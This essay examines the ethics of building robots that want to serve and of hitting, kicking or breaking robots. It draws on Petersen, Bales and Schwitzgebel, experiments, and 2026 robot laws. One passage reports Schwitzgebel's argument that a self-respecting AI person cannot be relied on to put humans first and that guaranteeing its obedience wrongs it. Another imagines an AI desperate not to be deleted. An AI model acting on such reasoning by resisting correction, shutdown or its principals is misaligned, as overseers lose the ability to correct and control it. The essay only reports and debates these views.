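Petersen is not certain he is right. He sometimes feels that there is "something ethically fishy here", but distrusts the feeling because people have often had similar feelings about those of another skin colour or religion. In his earlier paper, he also warns against the opposite mistake of accepting robot servitude too easily. Decent thinkers once believed they had good reasons for human slavery, and companies able to build willing servants would have a strong incentive to believe that doing so was acceptable.

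### The wife and the student

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) imagines a machine servant that is as clever as a human, happy in its work, free to leave, and never asked to do anything immoral. It has wanted to serve from the start, so nobody has overwritten any earlier wishes, but all its desires are connected with serving. Bales argues that making such a being would damage its *autonomy*, its ability to govern its own life, and that this is a strong reason not to make it.

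His first argument is about what the servant wants. He borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Hill, of a wife devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he likes, invites the guests he wants to see, and has sex whenever he is in the mood. She may be content, but she hardly seems to be running her own life. An AI servant would be worse off in this respect, because even the most deferential wife has some wishes of her own, while the AI vacuums only because somebody else wants a clean room.

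Hill thinks the wife lacks self-respect. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whose work Bales discusses, similarly object to an AI that would happily destroy itself to satisfy a trivial human wish, because if it matters as much as a human does, it has badly misjudged its own worth. They want designers to give such AIs a proper sense of their own worth and leave them open to adopting other values. Bales thinks the servant lacks self-respect even when it makes no great sacrifice, since all its reasons for acting depend on what someone else wants.

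This argument is convincing for a machine that wants to please, but much less so for Petersen's sewage-loving machine, which wants a clean sewer whether or not anyone else does. Bales knows this, and for such machines he relies on a second argument, about where their desires came from.

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two students, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard. Beth doesn't, and is doing well in her own way, but a dean who disapproves hypnotises her into becoming Ann's psychological twin. It is natural to say that only Ann is now autonomous. If that's right, two people with identical minds can differ in autonomy because of their pasts, which Petersen denies in the argument about the molecular copy.

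The example isn't a perfect match, since the dean took away Beth's way of life, and a newly made person has no earlier life to lose. Petersen suspects that people who object to willing servants are confusing them with victims of brainwashing. Bales has two replies. The first is that, on Mele's theory, makers can compel a desire at creation if they implant it so deeply that the person can't shed it in practice. Humans also have desires like that, such as wanting food and warmth, but we have many others that we can drop. The second, which he prefers, is that makers disrespect someone's agency when they direct it entirely toward the makers' own wishes.

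We might test this by imagining a creature identical to the servant, with the same love of sewage, that evolved by chance on another planet. We wouldn't pity it or try to cure it, and it would be odd to tell it that it lacked control of its life. We might still object to a company that built one to avoid paying wages. This suggests that Bales's second argument gives us more reason to criticise the makers' behaviour than to think the servant is damaged.

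A case from the sewers helps show why willingness alone doesn't reassure us. Newslaundry (2018) reports that Govind watched a video of a labourer covered in toxic waste, who described the work as a duty God had given him. Govind blamed caste for making workers think this way. Few of us would take the labourer's acceptance as a reason to leave him there. Unlike the sewage-lover, he faces infection and death, and may have given up other hopes. But in both cases, the people who benefit from the willingness helped produce it.

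Bales also argues that we can wrong a being without making it worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may wrong her even if she ends up no worse off. In a more serious example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a couple have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. That seems plainly wrong, even if the child's life is better than no life. But unlike a joyful servant, the child will presumably hate much of what happens to it. The example therefore applies to the servant only if we already agree with Bales that autonomy matters a great deal apart from happiness.

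Petersen likes to compare willing servants to retrievers, which people bred to enjoy fetching. Bales answers that dogs have many desires unrelated to us, and often want to go on fetching long after their owners have had enough. This answer also shows that designers could avoid most of Bales's objection by making a sewage-lover that has other interests and can grow tired of sewers. Petersen already allows for such a person, and Bales accepts that, at least on Mele's theory, ensuring that an AI serves us to some extent needn't damage its autonomy.

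Bales ends by acknowledging that autonomy may matter so much only because of something specific to humans, and that he may be wrong to expect an AI to need it.

### Newer replies

Petersen and Bales both discuss beings that have their desires from the first moment, but engineers train AI systems in stages, adjusting what the system tends to do as they go. If a system began to matter morally halfway through, further training to make it keener on its job could resemble what the dean did to Beth, and Petersen agrees that such changes to an existing person would be wrong. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) mentions that training can also be seen as something like a child's education, and notes that without it there would be no AI system at all. Unless someone can say when training stops creating a being and starts altering one, Petersen's defence may not cover any machine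 that a company could build.

Another reply is that keeping a machine happy may not be enough to treat it well. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI could be a person without feeling anything. They use the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that a person needs a sense of justice and a conception of what is worth pursuing in life. They don't think current systems have these abilities, but believe developers might be able to build them in deliberately. They also argue that people could seriously wrong a sentient AI by treating it as *merely* sentient and attending only to its feelings. *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, a forum post, similarly holds that AIs as capable as human adults would need liberty and legal rights, not just management of their welfare.

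On this view, designers of willing servants face an awkward choice. For Rawls, the second ability includes being able to revise one's aims. A servant built without that capacity isn't a person in this sense, though it may still have feelings that matter. If designers include it, they can't guarantee that the servant will keep wanting to clean sewers.

Some people are already writing servility into AI designs. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) contains a "constitution for the subordinate agent", which draws on Aristotle's account of people who are supposedly slaves by nature. Under these rules, the agent sets no goals of its own and treats obedience as its way of taking part in reasoning. This agent resembles the servant in Bales's first argument, although the rules alone don't give it moral status. The public may find such servility less troubling than Bales does. *What Makes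 AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which Americans said that sentient AIs would deserve respect but should remain subservient.

### A robot that likes being hit

The comic novelist Douglas Adams imagined an animal that wants to be eaten and can tell diners so. Arthur, one of the diners, thinks it's heartless to eat an animal that invites him to. His companion replies that this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten. Arthur can't find an answer and decides not to think about it.

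Petersen says only in a note that the animal is probably impermissible "on various grounds". In his main text, he says it would be wrong to design a person who longs to kill or cause pain, who will predictably be miserable, or who craves tasks that are dangerous *for them*. Designing the animal would break the last of these rules, since its favourite activity kills it.

A sparring robot that enjoyed being punched might not break any of Petersen's limits. It wouldn't be miserable, and with enough padding it wouldn't be in danger. Petersen notes that good engineering could probably make a robot safe in tasks that would be dangerous for a human. The limits would exclude a robot that craved blows hard enough to wreck it, and probably a shooting-range robot that longed for bullets, unless its mind was somewhere the bullets couldn't reach. They wouldn't clearly exclude a robot that felt each punch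 as pain and liked it, as some people like the burn of very hot chillies.

Bales, Schwitzgebel and Garza offer reasons why Petersen's limits may seem too permissive. One robot might enjoy sparring much as a human boxer does. It tries to win, has other interests, and can end a round when it has had enough. Another might want to be beaten because customers want to beat someone. Both fall within Petersen's limits, but all of the second robot's wishes depend on the customer's, and it would be hard to say that it respects itself. The first is much easier to defend, though its makers still chose its tastes for their own profit.

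Petersen's haggis reply is also weaker here, because injuring someone we wrongly assumed likes being hit is worse than spoiling dinner for a guest we wrongly assumed likes haggis. People who hit their partners already sometimes claim that the partner was asking for it, and a gym full of robots that really do want to be hit would not discourage that excuse.

It would also be hard to know whether the robot enjoys the work. A company selling a happy punching bag would have every reason to train it to say it was happy, so its saying so would be no better evidence than a recorded shriek. The owner couldn't tell a robot that loved its work from one that suffered but had been trained to seem happy. Bryson avoids this problem by advising manufacturers to build machines that can't mind how they are treated. Boxers would lose nothing in sparring, since BotBoxer can already dodge a punch without wanting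 anything.

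## Judging particular robots and choosing how to build them

The owner of a boxing gym can decide whether to buy a sparring robot without first working out what moral status is. For most machines, a few checks show that only one or two of the possible objections apply, and a small change to the machine often removes those.

### A procedure

1. Describe what the person does and why, without mentioning how the robot looks or sounds. "He punches a padded frame to practise combinations" is a fair start. "He beats up a crying robot" already contains a verdict.
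2. Find out what happens inside the machine between the blow and the response. If a sensor triggers a recording, set the direct reason aside. If the response has no such simple explanation, make a rough guess at the chance that something in the machine can feel.
3. List the people who could reasonably complain. They might include the owner, onlookers, people the robot resembles, workers it replaces, and anyone who has honoured it or grown attached to it.
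4. Ask what the user would miss if the robot lost its face and voice.
5. Ask what the user, or a child who is watching, is getting practice at, and where else they might do it.
6. Look for the cheapest change that would remove whatever objections are left. An owner who refuses a cheap change has to explain why.

Degradation comes up at the third step, because a thing without feelings can be degraded mainly through what it means to people. Only if the second step shows a serious chance that a machine can feel does it matter whether designers may make it want to do its work.

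In the six cases that follow, a strong objection is one that would justify giving up something useful, such as a sparring partner that can't get a concussion, while a weak objection justifies only a change with almost no drawbacks.

### A heavy bag with sensors

The punching bag measures the force of each punch and shows it on a screen. It has no face or voice, and the boxer wouldn't miss them. There is no serious reason to think the bag feels anything, and only an owner who hadn't agreed to its use could complain.

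No objection to punching this bag is worth acting on. Even the worry about the boxer's temper concerns the boxer's thoughts rather than the bag, because insulted students who punched a bag ended up angriest when they pictured the person who had insulted them. The verdict would change if someone taped a photograph to the bag or fitted it with a loudspeaker that played sobbing.

### A humanoid that cries and begs

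This robot has the same force sensors as the bag, plus a head, arms and recordings. It whimpers when a punch exceeds a certain force, and begs the boxer to stop after several hard punches. The direct reason not to hit it is no stronger than it was for the bag, because the recordings fully explain the begging. Many people will find that hard to believe while watching.

The indirect reasons against punching a robot that begs for mercy depend on who is punching it. They are serious for a customer who pays extra for the begging, since his enjoyment depends on apparent suffering, but they hardly apply to a boxer who wishes the begging would stop. Either man might get used to ignoring pleas for mercy, though no study has measured whether that carries over to people. This worry is enough to justify adding a mute button, but not to justify scrapping the robot.

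Begging doesn't improve anyone's boxing, so the gym should keep the robot and turn the begging off. A coach could justify keeping some of it if the robot cried out only when a boxer hit below the belt or after the bell, and the round then ended. Boxers would then be practising restraint, much as medical students do when a mannequin grimaces. If engineers couldn't trace the cries to a trigger and a recording, the gym would need to reconsider whether hitting the robot could harm it.

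### The same robot with somebody's face

If the gym gives the robot a real person's face, that person has a complaint even if the robot is silent and the boxer is in a good mood. Consent makes a big difference, so a coach who lends his face to the robot for a charity night has no complaint. An ex-partner who hasn't agreed has a strong one, partly because a man who builds a copy of her and beats it gives her some reason to fear what he will do next. A politician falls somewhere in between, since people have long burned effigies in protest, often mainly to insult the person depicted.

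An ethnic group can't consent in the way a coach can, because a member who agrees to model for the robot can't agree on behalf of everyone else it resembles. If customers choose the face because of the group, the objection is about as strong as any objection to mistreating a machine that feels nothing, and I can't think of a training benefit that would outweigh it. If the gym just bought whichever colour was on sale, putting a cheap cover on the robot is enough.

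Police trainers have a better reason than gyms to use realistic faces, because officers have to read expressions before deciding whether to shoot. They can meet that need by using varied faces and ensuring that no group appears more often as the threat. Training in which every armed target looks like a member of one minority would teach officers something false and insulting.

### A robot that cleans toilets

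Hytron, the restroom robot, has no feelings and no higher rank to lose, so the dirt is no reason to object to giving it the job. The people who could object are the cleaners who lose wages. Their complaint is fairly strong where the job was safe and they needed the money, but the manager should respond with decent redeployment or severance pay, since sparing the robot wouldn't help them. In a sewer, where the work kills people, the case for using a robot is overwhelming.

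A cleaner could also reasonably object to an advertisement that calls the work unfit for humans, although this is only a weak objection to the robot itself.

The machine's plain shape matters more than it seems to. Suppose a manufacturer sold a version that looked like a woman from the ethnic group that usually does the cleaning in the country where it was sold, with a maid's uniform and a servile voice. It would clean just as well, but the verdict on it would be much closer to the verdict on the robot with somebody's face.

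### A household humanoid that children kick

Ordering a robot about is different from kicking it. People use the machine by giving it orders, and a child who tells it to fetch a towel is doing roughly what a parent does when starting a dishwasher. Shouting the orders is a little worse, because some children in the small study of voice assistants went on to speak to people in the same tone.

Kicking is worse still, partly because of what children believe. *Punishable AI* (Rossmy, Völkel et al., 2020) mentions an experiment in which a researcher put a humanoid robot into a closet. Every child thought it would be fair to do this to a broom, 46% thought it was fair to do it to the robot, and 2% thought it would be fair to do it to a human. A child who kicks a robot while half believing that it can suffer is closer to trying to hurt somebody than an adult who kicks it knowing that it can't.

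Parents should stop their children from kicking a humanoid robot. The objection to the kicking is moderately strong because stopping it takes almost no effort and a toppling humanoid can injure a child. No one has shown that children who kick robots become violent. Parents shouldn't claim that the robot is in pain, which as far as anyone knows is false. It would be more honest to say that the robot might break, and that it isn't nice to enjoy making something cry.

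A child who kicks a robot once out of curiosity gives parents little reason to worry. They should be more concerned if the child waits for the robot to cry before kicking it again, or has also started hurting the cat.

### A sparring robot with a language model

If the humanoid's conversation comes from one of the most capable language models, the direct reason can't simply be set aside, because researchers disagree about whether such models could have experiences. But for the model, the punches may be less of a concern than other treatment, because it receives information about a blow only if somebody designed the system to send it.

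The earlier calculation, which used made-up numbers, counted each of 150,000 punches a year as a tenth as bad for a sentient robot as for a human. Suppose instead that the robot's model only reads about each punch and finds it a thousandth as bad. Even if the model were certainly sentient, the harm would equal that of 150 punches to humans a year, a tenth of the 1,500 that the robot prevents.

That sum leaves out insults and threats, which reach a language model directly. It also omits the objection that a being with a point of view shouldn't have to serve as a target, whatever the totals are. So the objection to punching the body is weak, while the objection to humiliating the model for an hour is somewhat stronger but still very uncertain.

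The gym can take some simple precautions. It can use the model as a coach and a separate dummy as the target, so that the model receives information about the boxer's dropped left hand and not about blows to "its" chest. It can let the model end a session when someone is abusive. It shouldn't buy a model trained to say that it loves being hit, because that training would remove what little we could learn from its answers. Using the robot would be much harder to accept if engineers fed the force readings into the model as something to avoid, and then found that it went to great lengths to avoid them.

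### Common mistakes

When people judge machines by their looks, they sympathize too much with some and too little with others. The begging humanoid gets sympathy that the heavy bag doesn't, although neither warrants it. To illustrate the opposite error, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, imagine an AI with all the interests of an adult human, housed in a bland box. It desperately wants to live, but can only display a message that deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks, followed by "Continue? Y/N". Most people who would never kill a pleading child for a pay rise might well press Y, even if they had been told that the box was a person.

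Building a robot to be mistreated also doesn't make it permissible to mistreat it. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a video game released in 2050, full of characters designed for players to punch and shoot. The characters feel nothing, but players think they are suffering. The designers could remove this mismatch by making the characters really suffer, but the fact that they were built for it wouldn't justify their suffering. The designers could instead make the characters *want* to be "tortured", which Schwitzgebel and Sebo call potentially problematic. In his draft *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel argues that a person with proper self-respect can't be relied on to put human interests first. On that view, a maker who guarantees an AI person's obedience has already wronged that person.

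People confuse arguments about robots most when they answer one objection as if it were another. "It can't feel anything" answers someone who thinks the robot is in pain, but not a woman who objects that the robot has her face. "I paid for it" answers only the objection about property. Critics also substitute one reason for another. Someone who is disgusted that a man enjoys mistreating a robot may claim that he will go on to attack people, because a prediction sounds more respectable than disgust. Nobody has the evidence to support that prediction, and when it fails, people dismiss the original objection too.

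People can have very different reasons for attacking delivery robots. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) describes three men in Sacramento who filmed themselves toppling a robot and slamming it into the pavement, with the caption "Protecting the world from AI". If they meant the caption, they were protesting against an industry, and we should judge them as we judge other people who smash things in protest. If they did it for views, of which the video got nearly 2.5 million, the caption was an excuse. In either case, whether the robot could feel is irrelevant to how we should judge them.

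### Feelings that fit the machine

Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose a general rule for designers, the *emotional alignment design policy*, which says that a machine should evoke emotional reactions that fit its actual capacities and moral status. People should feel about a machine that is a tool roughly as they feel about other tools, and they should be moved by the suffering of a machine that can suffer.

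A badly designed machine can lead people to *overshoot*, caring about it more than its status warrants, like a parent who buys luxury features for a chatbot with money the children need for emergency dental care. It can also lead them to *undershoot*, caring too little, as with the person in the bland box. Or it can prompt the wrong kind of reaction. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a company that trains its sentient digital assistants to express satisfaction at working 168 hours a week, when they actually want evenings and weekends off.

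By this rule, the heavy bag is well designed. The begging humanoid draws more sympathy than it warrants, and a label on its chest saying "I am not sentient" wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people can believe the label and still feel sorry for the robot. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that the state might let companies sell clearly labeled machines of this kind to adults, but perhaps not to children.

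The policy makes an exception for fiction and role-play, where people can cry over a character and return to normal afterwards. This seems right for a police exercise. But it also seems to allow a customer to pay to hear a robot beg, since he knows he is taking part in a pretence and goes home with no false beliefs about the machine. The policy covers whether feelings fit the robot, not whether it is decent to enjoy the pretence, so it can't replace the question about character.

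A bigger difficulty is that designers often don't know what status the machine has. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the policy assumes someone can assess this with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel and Sebo answer that the design should then express the uncertainty. For example, a language model could explain why nobody knows whether it is conscious. The more likely a machine is to matter, the more features such as faces and voices it could have. If a system probably has goals but probably has no feelings, its design should suggest goals and not feelings.

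This is sensible but hard to carry out, because nobody knows how expressive a face should be on a robot with a 1% chance of sentience, and people who see a face don't scale their concern to that probability. People also respond to features that a designer can't easily remove. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises an experiment with 1,163 people in which four features led participants to give an AI more moral consideration: a physical body, helpful behaviour, making its own decisions and expressing emotion. A sparring robot has to have a body, so people may sympathise with it more from the start than they would with an identical model on a laptop.

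Schwitzgebel also proposes avoiding the problem by not building machines whose moral status is radically unclear, which he calls the *design policy of the excluded middle*. Companies would make either obvious tools or beings that obviously deserve moral concern. The policy is easy to follow for sparring robots, since a boxer needs only a tool. It comes rather late for language models, whose moral status may already be radically unclear.

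### A robot with breakable legs

Some designs make mistreatment part of normal use. Rossmy and colleagues, in Munich and Augsburg, built a six-legged walking robot whose lower legs a person could snap off along a perforated line. They chose an insect shape because many people find it acceptable to kill insects, and they hoped the shape would make punishing the robot more acceptable too.

The experimenters told participants that the robot was learning to walk along a path, and that punishing it for stepping over the edge would help it learn. In fact it moved at random. In the first two trials people scolded it. In the next two they shone a flashlight at a light sensor placed where its eyes might be, and in the remaining trials they broke its legs. The robot trembled when people shone the light at it or touched its legs. If someone hesitated, an experimenter encouraged them to go on, but stopped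 the experiment after a third hesitation.

Twenty people completed the experiment, and the researchers had full videos of 19. Three of the 19 stopped at the first leg-breaking, and the other 16 continued until the robot no longer worked. Yet 14 of the 20 described some emotional response to breaking the legs, such as pity. Although the robot had no face, one person said that a piece of metal would have been easy to break, "But he kind of made facial expressions." Eleven people were reluctant because they didn't want to destroy something valuable.

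People were most comfortable with the flashlight, which did no lasting damage and only required pressing a button. Many felt awkward scolding the robot because they didn't know what to say to it.

Rossmy and colleagues ask whether a robot that imitates pain could discourage abuse. We can't tell from their experiment, because every robot trembled and the punishments always came in the same order. It does show that trembling doesn't stop most people when someone in charge tells them to continue. Nearly all the participants were students, so older people might have reacted differently.

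The design also had no engineering advantage. As the researchers acknowledge, a learning robot would receive a scolding, a flash of light and a broken leg as the same signal that it did something wrong. A red button would send that signal just as well without damaging the robot, and breaking the legs upset many of the people who did it. If a company wants customers to correct a household robot, it should give them a button.

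### Human shape or plain shape

Boxers have a decent reason to want a humanoid robot, because a real opponent has a head to aim at, arms that get in the way and a body that turns. A padded torso with marked target areas gives them most of this without a face. The case for a face is weaker, and one reason against it is Kim and McGill's finding that humanlike machines led people to see other people as less human.

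Companies sometimes give a robot a friendly face to protect it. Serve Robotics gave its delivery robots round white lights for eyes and human names. Its chief executive told The New York Times that vandalism was "very top of mind". People still kicked and tipped delivery robots throughout 2026. Plainer robots might have fared worse, and nobody has good statistics, so the attacks don't prove that the faces failed. But a face can also give an attacker something to talk to. One man in Los Angeles crouched down, looked into a robot's LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it again.

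If a machine might be able to feel, a plain shape would lead people to show it too little moral concern. For robots that run on language models, Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest mixing familiar features with strange ones, such as a face and voice with shifting, shapeless parts. They admit that users may just find this creepy.

### Cries or silence

The best argument for pain displays is that they sometimes discourage mistreatment, as the whimpering did in the Radboud experiments. The arguments against them are that they are false if the robot feels nothing, that people who ignore them may get used to ignoring cries, and that a few customers may buy the robot mainly for them.

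Designers can often discourage mistreatment without making a robot cry. The robot can flash a warning, switch itself off or leave. Rossmy and colleagues cite a robot for public spaces that moved closer to parents when their children approached, which seems much better than having it cry. Switching off also teaches a child the true lesson that people who kick machines don't get to use them.

### In private or in public

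When a man hits a robot in his garage, no bystander is upset and no child copies him. But he enjoys it just as he would in the street, and anyone whose face he has used for the robot without asking has the same complaint.

Using the robot in private can be worse than using it in a gym, because a garage has no coach or other members to notice if someone starts hitting it for the wrong reasons. This hardly matters for an adult with ordinary motives, but a gym that rents out robots with faces and voices would do well to keep them on the main floor rather than in a private room.

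### When training needs realism

Schwitzgebel and Sebo accept that a machine playing a human character may have to scream and bleed. Whether a training course needs this depends on what trainees must learn to notice.

Medical students have to recognise pain and stop causing it, so a mannequin that never reacted would teach them less. Boxers mostly need to learn distance, timing and combinations, which a silent robot can teach. Police and military training is harder to judge, because someone who has never heard a wounded person scream might freeze when it happens. That is a reason to include the sound, despite the risk that trainees learn to welcome it.

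Trainers could keep the screams but use them as a signal to check whether the threat is over, which officers need to do in real life. Some targets could drop their weapon and cry out, and a trainee who fired again would fail the exercise. The current robots log where each bullet lands, so counting the shots fired after a surrender should be a small addition. Before paying for realistic screams, an agency should also train one group with screams and another with a buzzer, then test both in the same realistic exercise. If the groups did equally well, the agency could do without the screams.

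### Darling's proposal

Owners and designers can make all these choices without any change in the law. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), Kate Darling, who ran the workshop with the toy dinosaurs, explores giving robotic companions limited legal protection, modelled on laws against animal abuse. This would restrict what people may do to these robots, but would not let a robot vote or own a house.

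In Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013), one of Darling's arguments assumes that society protects animals because people are attached to them, whatever the animals' own capacities. If that is why we protect dogs, we seem to have the same reason to protect a robot that people love just as much. Attachment does seem to explain why many countries treat dogs better than pigs, but most people would call that an inconsistency in the law, not a justification for it. A stray dog that nobody loves can still suffer, and suffering is a better reason to protect an animal than people's affection for it. The comparison with animals is therefore much weaker for a robot that can't suffer.

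Her other argument is Kant's, which still lacks evidence in the case of robots. A criminal law needs better support than a plausible guess, especially one that would also apply to violent video games.

### Mamak's proposal

Kamil Mamak, in *Should violence against robots be banned?*, tries to avoid both problems by protecting the public instead of the robot. Many legal systems ban in public some things that they allow at home, such as nudity and drinking alcohol. In Poland, for example, an indecent act in public can bring a fine of up to 1,500 zlotys. These acts needn't be wrong in themselves, but other people shouldn't have to watch them. Mamak thinks violence against robots should be treated the same way, and suggests this wording: "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment."

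The ban would cover only intentional, public violence against robots with bodies, and would exempt artistic performances. The punishment would be a fine or a reprimand. "Life-like" means that the robot looks like a person or an animal. Passers-by can see this for themselves, but they often can't tell how a robot interacts with people, which is what Darling's category of social robots depends on. Judging by looks makes sense in a law meant to spare the feelings of witnesses, though it is a mistake when we want to know what a robot can feel.

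The proposal still has problems. Many people dislike seeing someone spit or scream in the street, yet Mamak accepts that the law often allows both. Mamak answers that robot violence is a new problem and is better discussed early, but this hardly justifies fining anyone. Public disgust is also a risky basis for punishment, since crowds have been disgusted by couples of different races holding hands. Read literally, the draft would also cover engineers who test a legged robot's balance in a car park.

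Mamak also mentions that even a law that protects only witnesses might lead people to think robots matter for their own sake. Someone who believes present robots feel nothing would see this as a drawback of the law.

### Is property law enough?

Property law already covers most of the attacks that make the news. In 2026, police in Hollister, California, identified two men as suspects in the vandalism of robots surveying the pavements, one of which had what was probably beer poured on it (CBS News, *California pair accused of hitting, pouring beer on robots analyzing sidewalks*). In Missouri, a woman accused of pushing over a supermarket's inventory robot faced a felony charge, with damage estimated at more than $750 (KSDK, *Real-life game of Rock 'Em Sock 'Em Robots at Bridgeton Schnucks*). Arrests are rare because companies seldom call the police, and a new offence wouldn't change that.

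Property law doesn't stop an owner from beating his own robot in a playground, and it may not cover a kick that leaves no damage. A ban like Mamak's would cover both. But general laws on public disorder may already apply to the worst of these cases, and laws on threats and harassment may help the woman whose ex-partner films himself beating a robot copy of her. When an owner is just being unpleasant to his own machine in front of strangers, disapproval or a request to leave seems proportionate.

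This would change if there were good evidence that a kind of robot could suffer. Property law would then be as inadequate for those robots as it is for dogs, and their suffering would justify a cruelty law modelled on Darling's, even without her argument from attachment.

### The law in 2026

A limited search of news and legal commentary found no law in force in 2026 against cruelty to robots. American states have been legislating about robots and AI for other reasons, and some of the laws are easy to misread.

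A 2020 Pennsylvania law classes delivery robots as pedestrians for traffic purposes, which gives them no more moral status than a lorry has. Drivers must yield to the robots at crosswalks, and the robots must yield to people on foot. In October 2026, police in Philadelphia cited Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, for disorderly conduct after she refused to let one pass. "I was under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did," she said, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*.

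Other legislators want to rule out legal personhood for AI. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, who says AI shouldn't have "any more rights than a hammer would". He wants to prevent companies from blaming their software for accidents. Similar measures have passed or been proposed in states including Idaho, Utah and Missouri. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* describes a bill that would go further and declare AI systems "nonsentient entities". A legislature can decide who is liable for an accident, but its vote doesn't determine whether a machine can feel. Denying machines personhood also wouldn't rule out a law against mistreating them, since cruelty laws already protect dogs, which aren't legal persons.

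A Massachusetts bill from the same year would restrict weapons on robots and the use of robots to threaten or restrain people. Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* shows that the bill would protect people, not robots.

The law most relevant to pain displays may be one on chatbots, which New York's governor signed in October 2026 and which takes effect on January 1. It bars companion chatbots from leading users under 18 to believe that the chatbot "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions" (AFP, *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots*, 2026). It isn't clear whether this covers a talking humanoid. If it does, the maker of a household robot could be sued if the robot told a child "Stop, you're hurting me", but probably not if it said "I'm switching off because you kicked me".
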